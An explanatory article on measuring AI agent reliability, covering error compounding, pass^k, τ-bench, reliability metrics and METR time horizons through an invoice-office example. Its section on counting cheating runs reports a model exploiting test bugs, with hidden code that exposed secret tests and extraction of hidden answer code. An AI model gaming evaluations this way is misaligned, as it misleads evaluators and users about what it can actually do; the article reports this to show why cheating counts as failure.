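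The pⁿ model offers another explanation. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with d disks needs at least 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and squares the chance of success. An AI model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 60% with 9, 36% with 10, 13% with 11 and 2% with 12. A graph of these success rates against the number of disks looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the AI model is equally accurate on each move.

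Sinha and colleagues argue that the models had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this more directly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which all reasoned before answering. They gave the models an explicit rule for choosing which disk to move and asked them to list the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still fell sharply as the number of moves grew, even though the models only had to apply the rule.

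This is good evidence that execution failures can produce the collapse, though some models in the Apple study may also have planned badly. Raju and Netrapalli note that models can easily write code for problems like these, and a program can prevent slips in execution. For the same reason, an agent with a 200-line invoice should have a program compare the amounts.

### The same task at different lengths

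To find out whether the error rate itself rises with length, researchers need to vary the length of the same task. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with three tasks: replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, adding two N-digit numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols used in quantum mechanics. The study tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools, usually on 100 problems per length.

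A constant error rate didn't fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short strings and then dropped steeply. The length at which it reached 50% ranged from 7 to 344, depending on the model and task. Hou and colleagues summarise the pattern as

P(N) = exp(−b × N × a^(N−1)),

where b is the initial error rate and a is the factor by which it grows with each extra position. If a = 1, this is the constant error rate again. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Other curves with a similar shape fitted about as well, so the formula describes the drop without explaining it.

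Raju and Netrapalli also found that a constant error rate fits poorly. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate v and the number of directions in which an answer can go wrong. With two directions and a task of length c, it simplifies to

P(c) = 1 − exp(−1/(v × c²)).

The table compares the three formulas, with parameters chosen so that each gives 50% at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant error rate | Hou and colleagues, a = 1.03 | Raju and Netrapalli, two directions |
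|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 92% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 35% | 1% | 27% |
| 200 | 25% | 0% | 16% |

A company that extrapolated from short tests could therefore badly overestimate its agent's reliability on longer tasks. If the agent succeeded in 93% of 50-step runs, the pⁿ model would predict 86% success over 100 steps, but the other two formulas would both give about 50%. In this respect, LeCun's assumption of constant accuracy was too optimistic.

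Hou and colleagues think that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. The score counts only answers with no mistakes, so earlier mistakes can't explain why it drops. The chance that a so far correct answer goes wrong at the next step rises, perhaps because a longer problem gives the model more text to keep apart. Raju and Netrapalli propose that models pay a little attention to irrelevant symbols, and that these small disturbances build up until the model picks a wrong symbol. Their test with Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this explanation. When they had it label each digit with its place in the number, it multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

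If the error rate were constant, dividing a task into k parts wouldn't help, because the chance of getting all n steps right would still be (p^(n/k))^k = pⁿ. But when Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply the symbol strings in parts, the string length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no benefit under full grading, partly because even when both halves were correct, it joined them correctly only 82% of the time. The invoice office could likewise use separate runs for matching and payment, but the payment run would need an accurate record of what the matching run found.

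These tasks are much more uniform than an invoice procedure, and the models got no feedback from tools. The experiments show that we can't assume a constant error rate, but they don't show how long a procedure would have to be before an invoice agent started to fail.

### Longer tasks and harder tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, built 396 more realistic tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler harness, average success was 76.3% on tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

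Khanal and colleagues claim that success declines faster than pⁿ predicts. In one of their two examples, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task is equivalent to four short ones, the model should succeed on 0.758⁴ = 33.0% of long tasks, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The table applies the same calculation to all ten models.

| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Actual for long tasks |
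|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

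Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Medium tasks support the claim somewhat better. If one medium task equals two short ones, six models did worse than predicted.

The comparison is inconclusive anyway, because each group contains different tasks. A short software task is to fix one small bug, while a long one is to add a login system, which may need harder steps as well as more of them. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the agent had completed the first part of the task rose from 1% for short tasks to 25% for very long ones. Khanal and colleagues see this as a sign that errors lead to more errors, but it could equally mean that the very long tasks are harder from the beginning or have longer first parts.

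Averaging creates a bias in the other direction, making the estimated success rate on longer tasks too low. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the short tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, for an average of 75%. If every task became four times as long and followed pⁿ exactly, the average would be 53%, but applying the formula to the 75% average gives only 0.75⁴, or 32%. Human working time is also a poor substitute for the number of steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take a person just as long.

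The type of work mattered more than duration. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit by adding up the weights of the subtasks an agent completed. Between short and very long tasks, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, which is closer to handling invoices. Giving agents a notepad for their observations didn't improve any model's score on longer tasks and lowered the scores of six.

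Two of their other measures are less informative than they seem. One of them, the variance amplification factor, divides the variance of success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. A task that succeeds with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so the ratio mostly restates the success rates. Qwen3 32B succeeded on 72.7% of shorter tasks and 48.8% of longer ones, which gives (0.488 × 0.512)/(0.727 × 0.273) = 1.26, the published value.

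The second, the meltdown onset point, is meant to detect when an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent. It uses the entropy of the last five tool calls, −Σ q log₂ q, where q is each tool's share of the calls. An agent exceeds the threshold of 1.711 bits when it uses at least four different tools in five calls. An invoice agent that correctly fetched the order, fetched the receipt, compared the lines, checked the bank account and requested approval would exceed it, but an agent stuck repeating one call would score zero. This may be why two of the strongest models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, had the highest meltdown rates on very long tasks, at 19% and 13%.

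Newer models also do worse on longer tasks. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate mobile apps and grouped the tasks by the number of steps a person needed. GPT-5 completed 43.6% of tasks with up to 5 steps, 31.4% of those with 6 to 10 and 14.1% of those with more than 10. GPT-5.5 did best on the shortest tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest, but no model completed more than a third of the longest. Here too, the short and long groups contain different tasks, so length may not explain the whole drop. An invoice office can compare more fairly by giving its agent the same kind of invoice with 5, 20 and 80 lines.

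## Measuring reliability by repeating the same task

An agent can pay an invoice correctly today and get the same invoice wrong tomorrow, so one run at each length is not enough to make that comparison. Researchers therefore repeat each task several times to measure how often an agent succeeds on average and whether it succeeds every time.

### Three ways to count successes

Let p be the probability that a run of a particular task succeeds. A benchmark score is the average of p over all the tasks in the benchmark.

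| Measure | What it counts | Value for one task |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single run succeeds | p |
| pass@k | At least one of k runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ |
| pass^k | All k runs succeed | pᵏ |

Pass@k suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep the one that works, which an office can't do with a payment. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent has to get it right every time.

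Researchers don't know p, so they estimate these values from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of those groups, C(c, k) contain only successes, so the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If an agent pays an invoice correctly in six of eight runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the success rate of 6/8 would give 42%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average because chance variation in the number of successes raises the average of the cube. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, since any three of the eight runs include at least one success.

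### What the average hides

Suppose an office has ten equally common kinds of invoice and is choosing between two agents. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every kind. Agent B always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, invoices for partial deliveries.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Agent B is much easier to work with because the office can send partial deliveries to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent, whereas any invoice Agent A handles might be wrong.

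Pass@1 limits how low pass^k can be. The curve xᵏ bends upwards between 0 and 1, so the average of the k-th powers is at least the k-th power of the average (this is Jensen's inequality). Since pᵏ is also never greater than p,

(pass@1)ᵏ ≤ pass^k ≤ pass@1.

Agent A is at the lower limit, where every task is equally likely to fail, and Agent B is at the upper limit, where each task always succeeds or always fails. The lower limit assumes that runs are independent. It applies to the true probabilities, so an estimate from a few runs can fall below it by chance.

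Pass^k measures how reliably an agent succeeds on k attempts at the same task, not its chance of getting through a day of mixed tasks without a mistake. If eight invoices of random kinds arrive, both agents have a 43% chance of getting all eight right. Their pass^8 scores differ only because one agent's failures are more concentrated in particular kinds of invoice.

### τ-bench and its successors

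In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written policy and uses tools to change records. The customer's wording varies between runs, but each task has only one correct outcome. A run succeeds if the final database exactly matches that outcome and the agent has told the customer everything required. The grading does not check the agent's steps, so an agent could process a return without the confirmation that the policy requires and still pass.

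GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% on the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail was below 25%, which Yao and colleagues saw as a sign of inconsistency. A perfectly consistent agent with the same success rate would have scored 61%, far higher than GPT-4o. But if every task had been equally likely to fail, GPT-4o would have scored only 0.612⁸, or 2%. Many of its failures must therefore have been concentrated in particular tasks.

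Removing the policy from GPT-4o's instructions lowered its retail score by only 4.4 points, so most of its successes there probably came from common sense. On the airline tasks, which have more arbitrary rules, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

Later versions cover more kinds of work. τ²-Bench added telecom support. τ-trait, which *CAST* (2026) uses to test agents, has 218 tasks in four fields with more varied customer behaviour. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, also reports the ratio of pass^k to pass@1. This ratio is the chance that, once a run of a randomly chosen task has succeeded, k − 1 more runs of that task would all succeed. For k = 8, it is 48% for Agent A and 100% for Agent B.

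Newer models still vary between runs. In *E-Bench* (2026), a separate test in which agents make changes in software products, the leading model, Kimi-K3, had an average success rate of 73.8%. It succeeded in at least one of three runs on 87.6% of the tasks (pass@3) and in all three on 58.8% (pass^3). It therefore had mixed results on 29% of the tasks and failed all three runs on 12%. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 25%.

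### Errors in the test

A task that an agent never completes may itself be faulty. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the policy forbids. Other tasks were ambiguous, or impossible because they involved past dates.

GPT-4o's airline score is therefore hard to interpret. If all its successes were on the 26 sound tasks, its success rate on those was 68%, not 35.2%. In March 2026, the best of the 13 agents that Princeton lists got 83.1% on the sound tasks.

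Repeated runs can help to find errors in the test itself. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo attempt each retail task more than 40 times, then checked the instructions of every task it rarely or never completed. An office whose invoice agent fails the same test case every time should likewise check the expected answer before concluding that the agent is at fault.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent handles n invoices without a failure. If its true success rate were 99%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

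n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298,

so about 300 runs without a failure support a claim of at least 99% reliability at 95% confidence. A claim of 99.9% needs about 3,000. If there is one failure, the requirement for 99% rises from 299 runs to 473.

An agent has to be considerably more than 99% reliable to be likely to complete 299 runs without a failure. An agent that is 99.9% reliable would do so about 74% of the time.

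These numbers assume that the runs are independent and that the invoices are a random sample of those the office receives. Running 30 invoices ten times each also gives 300 runs, but if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given invoice, the repeats add nothing, and 30 successes support a claim of only about 90%. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) allows for this when it compares agents. It draws tasks at random 10,000 times, keeping all the runs of each task together, to find the range of likely differences. An office needs many different invoices to estimate the agent's failure rate, and a few repeats of each to see whether the failures are predictable.

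Establishing the right answer for each invoice and keeping the results up to date may be harder than paying for the runs. A τ-bench retail run with GPT-4o cost about 61 cents in 2024, including the simulated customer, so 3,000 runs would have cost about $1,800. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that anyone claiming a system is reliable must define failure, describe the operating conditions, and provide evidence for the exact system in use. If the company changes the model, the prompt or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

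### Partial and strict grading

The definition of failure can change a score as much as the choice of model does. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 desktop computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier claim. A new email changes the task partway through, and the records contain an inconsistency that the agent has to ask the user about.

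Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, which give each task a score s between 0 and 1. The partial score for the whole test is the average of s across tasks, and the strict score is the share of tasks with s = 1. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Strict | Partial | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
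| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but finished five or six fewer tasks. Partial scores and completion rates differ most on long tasks. Both models finished 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and neither finished any that take more than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high.

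Partial credit helps a developer see whether an agent is improving, but it is a poor guide to whether an office can rely on the agent. If an invoice had 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that skipped only the bank account check would score 96%.

Even strict grading covers only what the test's designers thought to check. OSWorld 2.0 audits side effects separately. In one example, an agent uploads a project as asked but also exposes a secret access key stored in one of the project's files.

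Later scores on the test are not always comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results for 82 of the tasks. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can run shell commands directly, while the main baselines typically use only the screen.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a success rate leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They divide reliability into consistency (the agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (it copes with changed conditions), predictability (its confidence indicates whether it succeeded) and safety (its failures do limited harm).

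They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks and 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to search the web, read files and run code. Each agent attempted every task five times, with random sampling switched off where the model allowed it. The table gives the twelve measures and the range of scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page. The best score on every measure is 1.

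| Dimension | Measure | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between two runs' shares of each type of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of actions to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into another | 0.58–0.78 |
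| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Success with faults divided by normal success, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool names | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio with reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
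| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, in bands of similar confidence | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
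| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that have one | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Within consistency, the two measures of actions together count as much as outcome or resources does alone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would still score highly.

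The agents generally took similar actions in each run, but in a different order. The order may not matter when an agent is looking up records, but it matters a great deal if the invoice agent requests approval after making the payment.

### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

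The scale makes the gains look smaller than they are. The Princeton agent with the lowest overall score, 0.69, succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks, so even a very poor agent starts well above zero. The leading agent scored 0.87 with an accuracy of 74.6%. The distance from a perfect score is 58% smaller for the leader, and its failure rate is 70% smaller. Reliability still lags on this calculation, but by much less than a comparison of 0.69 with 0.87 suggests. (These are the worst and best agents, not necessarily the oldest and newest.)

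In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach 100% in three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Reworded instructions and broken tools

To test sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of every instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. Most recent models coped well on the airline tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA. Only a few sequences of tool calls make sense in the airline test, whereas slightly misreading a GAIA question can send the agent to the wrong websites. Some rewordings may also have lost information, because the only filter the researchers describe removed very short versions.

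The agents seemed to tolerate tool faults much better. When the researchers made 20% of tool calls go wrong through time-outs, server errors and similar faults, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate.

This test was mild because retries fixed most faults before the agent saw them. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, before returning an error to the agent. The agent therefore sees an error in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of its calls. An agent that made ten calls would see no errors in about 81% of runs. Because these agents rarely had to deal with a failed tool, the result is consistent with the earlier finding that agents often call the same failed tool again.

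### Knowing when it has failed

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Recent models, especially Claude models, are much better calibrated than older ones.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which tasks it got wrong. If it gets 90% of invoices right and reports 90% confidence in every one, its calibration is perfect, but a supervisor can't use its ratings to decide which invoices to check. That requires discrimination, which means giving higher ratings to correct invoices than to incorrect ones. Guessing would score 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination generally improved in newer models on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it fell for some of the newest. Even on the airline tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave ratings that were modestly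 useful for identifying their successes.

The Brier score is meant to combine both qualities, but it also depends on accuracy. An agent with accuracy a that always reports confidence a scores 1 − a(1 − a), or 0.91 for the invoice agent that always reports 90%. By this calculation, 12 of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker would have scored better if they had reported their average accuracy every time. One agent succeeded on 80.0% of tasks and scored 0.81, but would have scored 0.84 with a constant answer of 80%. This average isn't available to an agent in advance, but a company can measure it by testing the agent. The office would learn more from its own records of which kinds of invoice go wrong than from most of these agents' confidence ratings.

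### Violations and their severity

GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules. On the airline tasks, recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund, which would also worry an invoice office.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. They weight low severity at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1. On the Princeton tracker, the average weight was at least 0.5 for ten of the 15 agents, so the remaining violations are not all trivial. These judgements depend on GPT-4o, an old model whose reliability as a judge is uncertain.

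### Objections to the measures

An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Princeton's lowest-ranked agent failed five tasks in six, but its outcome consistency was 0.80, the fifth highest. Rabanser and colleagues defend the measure because consistent failures are easier to find and work around, as with Agent B and partial deliveries. That is a good reason to measure consistency, but a company should always read the score alongside the success rate. Pass^k avoids the problem because only successes raise it.

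The outcome measure has also changed. A mistake in the first version's formula gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same result. Under the corrected formula, a task scores 0.36 if four of the five runs succeed and 0.04 if three do. With only five runs, the measure still somewhat overstates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but random variation between runs gives it 0.2 on average.

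Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for conclusions about a whole industry. Each airline task counts for almost 4 points of accuracy, and the researchers tried only one harness for each benchmark. In the earlier GAIA tests, agents could find some of the correct answers in a file or on websites, so the Princeton team blocked access to both and reran the final tests. An invoice office should use the study to decide what to measure and get the numbers from its own invoices.

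The last objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would make separate reliability measures unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that is always right but say current agents are far from that. For outcome consistency, the objection applies well before accuracy reaches 100%. Outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)² when accuracy a is above 50%, by the same inequality as for pass^k. This minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so a 99% accurate agent will almost certainly score as consistent.

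High accuracy is much weaker evidence of the other qualities. An agent that gets 99% of invoices right may still do badly when someone rewords the procedure, or the 1% it gets wrong may include the payments to forged accounts. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. Demonstrating 99.999% accuracy would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

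### Systematic and variable errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) treats the difference between Agent A and Agent B as a question about the kind of error a model makes. It divides error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is a tendency to choose a particular wrong answer and variance is a tendency to switch between answers. The share of error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. In a synthetic test, variance came to dominate as models grew. This fits the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, which they attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task.

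The same division works for pass/fail results. A task with success probability p has an expected error of 1 − p, which is the sum of (1 − p)² for bias and p(1 − p) for variance. Over a whole test, the variable share of the error is therefore

(pass@1 − pass^2) / (1 − pass@1).

This is 90% for Agent A and zero for Agent B. Kimi-K3's results on E-Bench imply a pass^2 of about 64%, so roughly 37% of its error was variable and the rest was systematic. If an invoice agent had the same mix, the office could reduce the systematic errors by correcting a rule or sending certain kinds of invoice to a clerk. The variable errors could occur on any invoice that the agent sometimes gets wrong, so the office would have to check those invoices every time.

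## Task length as a measure of reliability

Testing an agent on ordinary invoices doesn't show how it would do on a job ten times as long. The usual way to compare agents on long work is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability. Length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025.

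### From human times to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

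Professionals with about five years' experience worked for a total of 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no successful attempts.

Each agent then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures,

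P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls with length. At t = h the formula gives one half. Setting P to 80% gives the 80% horizon,

t₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon when β = 1, and 18% as long when β = 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

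The horizon describes how hard a task is, and an agent usually needs much less time than the person did. The task must also be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current results, explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task. By the same reasoning, a pile of invoices that takes a clerk a day is many short tasks.

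### The latest values

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Since then, METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to test newer models. In January 2026 it moved to Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous suite (METR, 2026). In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even this suite as nearly saturated.

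In May, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The estimate was very uncertain, since its 95% interval ran from 8.5 hours to 55. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable. To test Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) relied on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

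In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best available summary of its horizon results is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

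### Counting runs in which the agent cheated

The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended more on a scoring rule than on the tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

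| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top and bottom estimates differ by a factor of at least 24. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why its interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It thinks the model's real ability is close to that of its rivals, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI shared.

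The 11.3-hour figure may understate what the model could do if it tried honestly, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it. An office deciding whether to rely on an agent should still count cheating as failure. If the invoice agent marks a bank account as confirmed because the payment software requires it, the invoice gets paid without anyone having checked the account.

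### A half-life for agents

The 50% horizon doesn't by itself tell an office how long a task can be if the agent must succeed 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for converting one into the other. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, given that it hasn't failed already. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

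P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under this rule, the horizon for a success rate q is h × ln(q)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon. If they double every 3.6 months, the delay is just under two years.

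Ord thought the model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Later results fit it less well. The table compares the rule with METR's estimates on its original suite. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, records the figures for GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
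| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |

From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. A company that looked only at the 50% figures would have expected the newer model to handle much longer tasks.

Some of that contrast comes from how METR fitted the curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted the public data from the same suite with a different method and got a 50% horizon of only 132 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a slope of about 1. This implies an 80% horizon of 33 minutes, close to METR's 27, so in this case the 80% horizon differed less between the two fits than the 50% horizon did. METR also corrected a mistake in its own fitting in March 2026, but it is unclear how much of the difference between the fits that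 explains.

### Horizons at high reliability

An invoice office needs a success rate well above 80%. The next table starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and calculates the horizons at other success rates in two ways. One uses Ord's constant hazard, and the other uses METR's type of curve with a slope of 0.8, roughly what GPT-5's two horizons imply. The rows below the first are extrapolations from these formulas, not measurements of any agent.

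| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 10 seconds |

The formulas give task lengths that differ by a factor of less than two at 80% reliability but more than four at 99%. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that involve two days' work may therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes, and the data don't show exactly how few.

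METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the short tasks had a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent would score 98% on them, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Why the hazard might seem to fall

In early 2026, two blog posts argued that Ord's constant hazard was wrong. Fergus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

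P(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

in which s sets the scale and κ sets the direction of the hazard. With κ = 1 the hazard is constant, with κ below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and with κ above 1 it rises. As Zhao reports, Hamilton found values of about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. Ord then withdrew his earlier hypothesis and concluded that the hazard for AI agents systematically declines during a task.

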